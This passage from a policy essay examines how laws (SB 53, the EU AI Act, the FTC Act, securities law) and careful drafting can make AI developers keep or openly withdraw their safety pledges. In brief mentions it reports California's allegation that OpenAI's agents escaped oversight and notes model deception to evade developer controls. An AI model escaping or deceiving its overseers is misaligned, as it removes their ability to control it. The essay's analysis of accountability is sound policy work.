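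Promising less is therefore a much weaker strategy in Europe than in California. A developer that removes the substance from its framework may comply fully with SB 53, but in Europe it could be violating the underlying duty to reduce risk. Europe's fines are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies the three maximum penalties to the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue.

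| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 30 per cent chance | Delay that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | Under 3 hours |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | About 8 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $180 million | About 66 days |

Only the European fine is large enough to make a four-week delay the cheaper choice. This comparison overstates the fine's effect, since regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the chance of a fine would be lower if the Commission had trouble proving that a framework was inadequate. But even a 13 per cent chance of the full fine would have a higher expected cost than the delay.

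### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first known test of the law, and it seems to have led to no public decision. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it rather than break it.

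The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency services official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The emergency services office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

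Her uncertainty follows from the law's design. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but the law's text supports it on this point. Because of the same gap, no evidence supports the 30 per cent used in the fine calculation. The true chance that the Attorney General hears of a violation, sues and wins may be much lower.

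### California sues under older laws

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on more general laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

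The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct, and no court has ruled. If the claim succeeds, a company could be liable for a false assurance about its internal research even if the assurance wasn't in its framework.

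The possible sanctions are also heavier. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in this way over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices it considers illegal, Associated Press reported. Such an order would take away the saving, G, from a violator that is caught. With the original numbers in the payoff comparison, a caught company would then lose 23 instead of 15, and secret violation would beat leaving only if the chance of detection were below about 22 per cent. For promises that are expensive to keep, the order would also work better than a fixed fine, because it grows with the amount the company gained. But a court might struggle to work out how much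 of OpenAI's profit came from inadequate monitoring.

### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements anywhere in the United States. On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over the possible dangers their technology poses to consumers, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, were separately seeking information from OpenAI.

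Under the FTC Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect their choices or conduct. A false claim that a company has tested a product could easily mislead consumers, but materiality is harder to show for many safety pledges. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may not care whether its developer tested it for help with biological weapons. A hospital or bank that relies on a developer's security promises has a much better claim to have been misled.

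A company that meant to keep its pledge but later broke it was honest when it made the pledge. The deception begins when it keeps telling customers that it complies. Open withdrawal ends that claim, so the general law, like SB 53, encourages it over secret violation.

Quietly revising a policy also carries some risk. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, shared it, and then rewrote its privacy policy without properly telling them. Those customers had given the company their data because of the old promise, but few users have given an AI developer anything comparable in return for a safety pledge.

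The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead it obtains an order, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. An AI developer under an order about its safety claims would therefore face a much larger penalty for its second false statement than for its first.

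### Deceiving investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave investors, too, a reason to examine its safety claims. Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for material errors and misleading omissions in its registration statement, even if nobody intended to deceive. For statements made elsewhere, investors must generally show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. This second rule also covers sales of shares in private companies, so a developer can't avoid it by staying private.

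False statements about safety have been expensive in other industries. Massey Energy, a coal company, agreed to pay investors $265 million after an explosion killed 29 miners and contradicted its claims about its safety record. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after two crashes. Either sum exceeds the $77 million that the delay costs in the example.

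A developer's prospectus can mislead investors if it warns that the developer might fail to follow its safety policy when it already has. Federal courts have treated similar warnings as misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. This gives a listed company the same reason to avoid precise promises as SB 53 does.

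Investors can also recover only their losses, and they must show that the share price fell because the truth came out. Massey and Boeing paid after fatal accidents. Revealing a violation that did no visible damage might not lower the share price, even if the violation mattered a great deal to the public. Investors may not mind, for example, that a company skipped a test to bring a product to market sooner. So securities law adds most to the penalty for violations that could end in a disaster, a lawsuit or the loss of major customers.

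### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. According to Gallagher, the White House asked Congress to do so in March 2026, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks as a replacement. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict.

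Congress does not appear to have acted on the request. When the California Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena of OpenAI, it counted three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, all of which Bonta had opposed. In November, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement its law. Anthropic wants a national transparency law that would prohibit developers from lying about following their frameworks. Such a law would keep the main feature of SB 53 but replace the separate state rules.

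If Congress overrode the state laws and didn't replace them, developers could again ignore their safety frameworks without breaking any American law written to enforce them. Developers that claimed to follow frameworks they were ignoring would still risk liability under the FTC Act and securities law. A developer that said nothing about its compliance would face less of that risk, and without SB 53 it would no longer have to publish a report with each new model.

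## How can a pledge be written so that a company that cannot keep it says so?

The wording of a pledge, like laws and inspections, affects whether a developer that is struggling to keep it admits this. A drafter can change three terms in the payoff comparison: the exit cost, the detection probability and the saving from not keeping the pledge. Most drafting choices change more than one of these, sometimes with opposite effects on honesty.

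### Notice, reasons and a record of changes

Treaties usually require a state to wait before its withdrawal takes effect, but few require it to give reasons. Helfer describes most withdrawal notices as stylised letters of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception, and the landmine convention requires "a full explanation". Even then, the departing state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

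A developer could promise to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing and to publish its reasons. Rivals and governments would have time to respond, and the developer couldn't withdraw to rush out a model it had already finished. But the notice period also makes withdrawal useless to a company with an urgent problem. If the company in the earlier example wants to skip tests on a model due next week, the pledge will still apply when the model is released. At detection probabilities between 1/3 and 7/15, the company therefore cheats when it would otherwise have withdrawn openly.

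Under the Geneva Conventions' stricter rule, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until peace. Similarly, a developer's old promise could continue to cover every model already in training when the developer gives notice. That would stop the developer from leaving just as the promise began to matter, but it would also make cheating more tempting.

A dated log of every change, with the old versions attached, makes a quiet revision easier to detect and takes almost no work to keep. Anthropic has such a log. As of May 2026, it included marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Those three had widened the competitor clause, dropped the promise to define tests a level ahead and ended the promise to pause. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite may be unreadable, so a better rule would require a plain list of every duty the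 company had removed or weakened. Readers still could not tell from a log whether the company had followed the text.

### Escape clauses and promises that depend on rivals

A pledge can give a company that can't wait 90 days an escape clause to use at once, provided the company publicly announces that it is using it. OpenAI promises such an announcement if it relaxes its requirements because of a rival. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which left it to judge what was acceptable. A narrower clause would require the company to name the missing safeguard and the date by which it would be in place.

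The main danger is that developers will overuse the escape clause. In trade, governments had to compensate the exporters they hurt or face retaliation, but a developer that suspends a safety test compensates nobody. A limit on how often it may use the clause could partly replace that deterrent, because each use would leave it with fewer uses for later emergencies.

A company can also make a promise that applies only while its rivals do the same. This reduces the gain from breaking the promise, since the company no longer falls behind by keeping it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains commitments of this kind. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have written that into the text. From October 2024 the policy did contain such a condition, but in a footnote rather than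 in the same sentence as the promise, where it belongs.

A developer that makes one of these conditional promises can't see its rivals' private safeguards and gains by assuming the worst about them. A drafter can reduce this problem by naming the rivals and choosing a condition that everyone can check, such as whether each has published an outside tester's report. One careless company could still release all the others from their promises.

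### Thresholds that outsiders can measure

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its exact goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's business, whereas the White House pledges of 2023 asked even companies that mostly don't develop models to provide strong protection for model weights.

Measurable terms make violations easier to detect and leave less room to dispute what a pledge means. But developers don't yet know how to measure some of the most important dangers. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not say in much detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Five weeks later, it had to clarify its threshold for automated research, which was defined as two years of progress compressed into one, because readers had noticed that "progress" could mean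 either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity.

Outsiders can check a pledge more easily if it specifies procedures, such as giving a tester access to the model for a set period. But chemical companies could have all the required procedures and still pollute. A developer may also train a model to do well on a test named in the pledge without making the model any safer.

### Lighter consequences for companies that confess

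A company that discovers its own violation may keep quiet because confessing would bring the same punishment as being caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to change this since 1995. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain that one part of an EPA fine takes back what the company gained and another punishes it. A company escapes the punitive part if it finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and acts to prevent a repeat. If it meets the other conditions but finds the violation in some other way, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75 per cent. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and it does not reduce the part of the fine that takes back the gain.

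*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting. Authorities don't have to search for violators who come forward, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

The payoff comparison shows why the size of the discount matters. The company that would lose 9 by leaving either complies or cheats. At a detection probability of 0.2, it expects to lose 4 by hiding a violation, 1 from concealment and 3 from the risk of being caught. If it would lose 3.9 by confessing, it will still break the pledge, but it will admit it. But the same offer would lead a company that used to comply at a detection probability of 0.6 to break the pledge too, because it would get 14.1 by violating and confessing instead of 10 by complying.

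The EPA takes back what a company gained from a violation, so nobody profits from breaking a rule and then confessing. But a deliberate violator who is unlikely to be caught then has no reason to come forward. The discount for confessing works best for honest mistakes, where the company has gained little and mainly wants to avoid punishment.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined about 3,400 self-reported violations in 137 cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of these, but only 17.0 per cent of the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations also carried smaller fines before any discount. In a 1998 newsletter, the EPA highlighted 600 self-reported violations, of which 511 concerned one telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries.

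Regulators may still learn something useful about a company from its confession. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) found that plants covered by the Clean Air Act that reported themselves later complied better, and that regulators inspected them less. A later draft, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found strong evidence of improvement only among plants that already had clean records. The version published under that title in 2011 concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified.

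Too much leniency can increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Many American states passed their own laws to protect companies that audited themselves. Guerrero and Innes compared these laws using state-level industry data from 1989 to 2003. Limited protection tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

Leniency also depends on a credible threat. Toffel and Short report that earlier studies mostly found that companies confessed when they feared getting caught, for example after a recent inspection, though the evidence is mixed. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a later study of whether firms keep promises to police themselves, which found that being watched mattered more than being threatened.

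Nobody inspects or fines a developer for breaking a purely voluntary pledge, and its customers and critics can't agree in advance to treat it more leniently for reporting itself. The pledge can therefore only set consequences that the company accepts for itself. A company that reports its own failure in time might only have to repair it and publish the facts, while an outsider would investigate if somebody else found the failure first. Anthropic's admission in 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late looks much like the paperwork violations that companies report to the EPA. It shows that a developer will admit small failures, which is easier than admitting large ones.

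### Who approves a change

A pledge can require that any change be approved by someone who doesn't work for the company's managers. This makes it harder for managers to weaken a promise just before a release. Anthropic similarly requires some of its Risk Reports to be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that oversees the company's mission.

Requiring approval for changes to a pledge means little if the approvers depend on management for information or are reluctant to oppose it. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. But if the approvers have a strong veto, managers who can't get permission to change a promise may break it secretly. Giving an outsider the right to publish objections would make a bad change embarrassing without blocking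 an honest one.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a developer has promised to "test models adequately before release." The developer alone decides what "adequately" means. A version that combines several of these drafting choices might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative).

> (1) Before anyone outside the company can use a new or updated model, we will run the twelve tests in the annex on the exact version we plan to release, and publish the results. The outside tester named in the annex will have that version for at least 20 working days and will publish the dates. (2) If we release a model before completing these steps, we will announce it that day, list the missing steps, give our reasons and finish within 30 days. We may do this only once in any 12 months. (3) If we discover that we have broken this promise, we will publish the facts within 21 days and complete the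 missing work. If someone else discovers it first, the outside tester will investigate and publish its findings. (4) We will publish any weaker version of this promise, with the changes marked and our reasons, 90 days before it takes effect. The old version will still cover every model already in training on the day we publish.

Suppose the developer finishes a model on day 1 and expects a rival to release one on day 10. Twenty working days take four weeks, so if the developer keeps the promise, it releases its model almost three weeks after its rival.

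| What the developer could do | Does the clause allow it? | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the tests and release on day 29 | Yes | The results and the tester's dates |
| Use the exception and release on day 10 | Yes, once a year | An announcement naming the missing tests |
| Announce that it is leaving | Yes, but the promise still covers this model | The new text and the reasons |
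| Run all twelve tests with little effort | Yes | Reassuring scores |
| Use the model only inside the company | Yes | Nothing |
| Give the tester an earlier version | No | Perhaps a mismatch with the released model |
| Skip the tests and say nothing | No | Missing results and dates |

The clause makes it hard to hide the crudest form of cheating, which is skipping the tests without telling anyone. It also gives an honest company a permitted way to meet its deadline. Without that option, precise wording removes a company's excuses and can lead it to hide a violation.

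The company then has a reason to run weaker tests, and outsiders are least able to judge the quality of the tests. The pledge could let the tester comment publicly on how much effort the company put into them, though the tester would need access to the company's methods. The company could also give notice of withdrawal every few months as a precaution, so that it was always about to be free of the pledge. The pledge would then be worth very little, but everyone would be able to see that from the repeated notices.

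The exception could become routine without the annual limit, but under the limit, a developer that has used its exception in March and faces another deadline in June has the same reasons to cheat as it would if there were no exception.

### Should leaving be easy or hard?

People who want exit to be difficult argue that others can't rely on a promise the company may drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Helfer notes that states invest less in complying with a treaty if they fear that their partners will leave. Strict exit terms also discourage insincere governments from joining. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says one of his original hopes was that safety frameworks would create "forcing functions", so that a company would hurry to build a safeguard because it couldn't proceed without it. If managers can simply edit the rule, they have much less reason to hurry. Weak promises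 may also spread to other companies. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, thezvi asked why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The opposing argument is that making withdrawal difficult leads companies to hide failures or never promise anything difficult. Helfer warns that onerous exit terms can prevent states from reaching an agreement, or lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. In *Exiting Treaties*, he calls a permissive exit clause a "safety valve" for states that would otherwise become habitual violators.

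Treaties provide some evidence for each side. In a sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. So governments sometimes make serious promises without an exit clause, though the sample doesn't show whether they kept those promises.

Members sometimes leave even when a treaty has no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's treaty provided for withdrawal. They returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as a pause in membership. North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997. The UN did not accept the withdrawal, and in 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report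 under the treaty. The lack of an exit clause kept North Korea formally bound, but the report is weak evidence that it treated its people any better.

None of this evidence shows whether easier exit reduces hidden violations, which a drafter would need to know. Negotiators choose a treaty's exit terms along with its demands, so their effects are hard to separate. The EPA research concerns companies that can't withdraw from the Clean Air Act and can be inspected and fined, whereas an AI developer can leave its pledge and usually faces neither inspections nor fines.

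Anthropic's policy led it to build the ASL-3 safeguards even though the policy was revisable, which suggests that a promise can be useful even if it is easy to change. But many employees thought the promise was much firmer than it was, and that belief may have been what pushed the company to act. The Frontier Safety Roadmap will be a better test, because Anthropic openly describes its goals as changeable. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it, and readers will be able to check this against the old versions, which it keeps online.

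Until there is better evidence, the payoff comparison suggests different exit terms for different promises. When outsiders can easily check a promise, such as one to give a tester the model, making exit hard should mostly produce compliance. It is more likely to produce concealment when they can barely check the promise, as with the protection of model weights, so it is better to let the company suspend such a promise easily but require it to report the suspension. Because a public report could alert thieves to weak defences, the company would have to report suspended security promises confidentially to a regulator or auditor, who could tell the public after the company had fixed the weakness.
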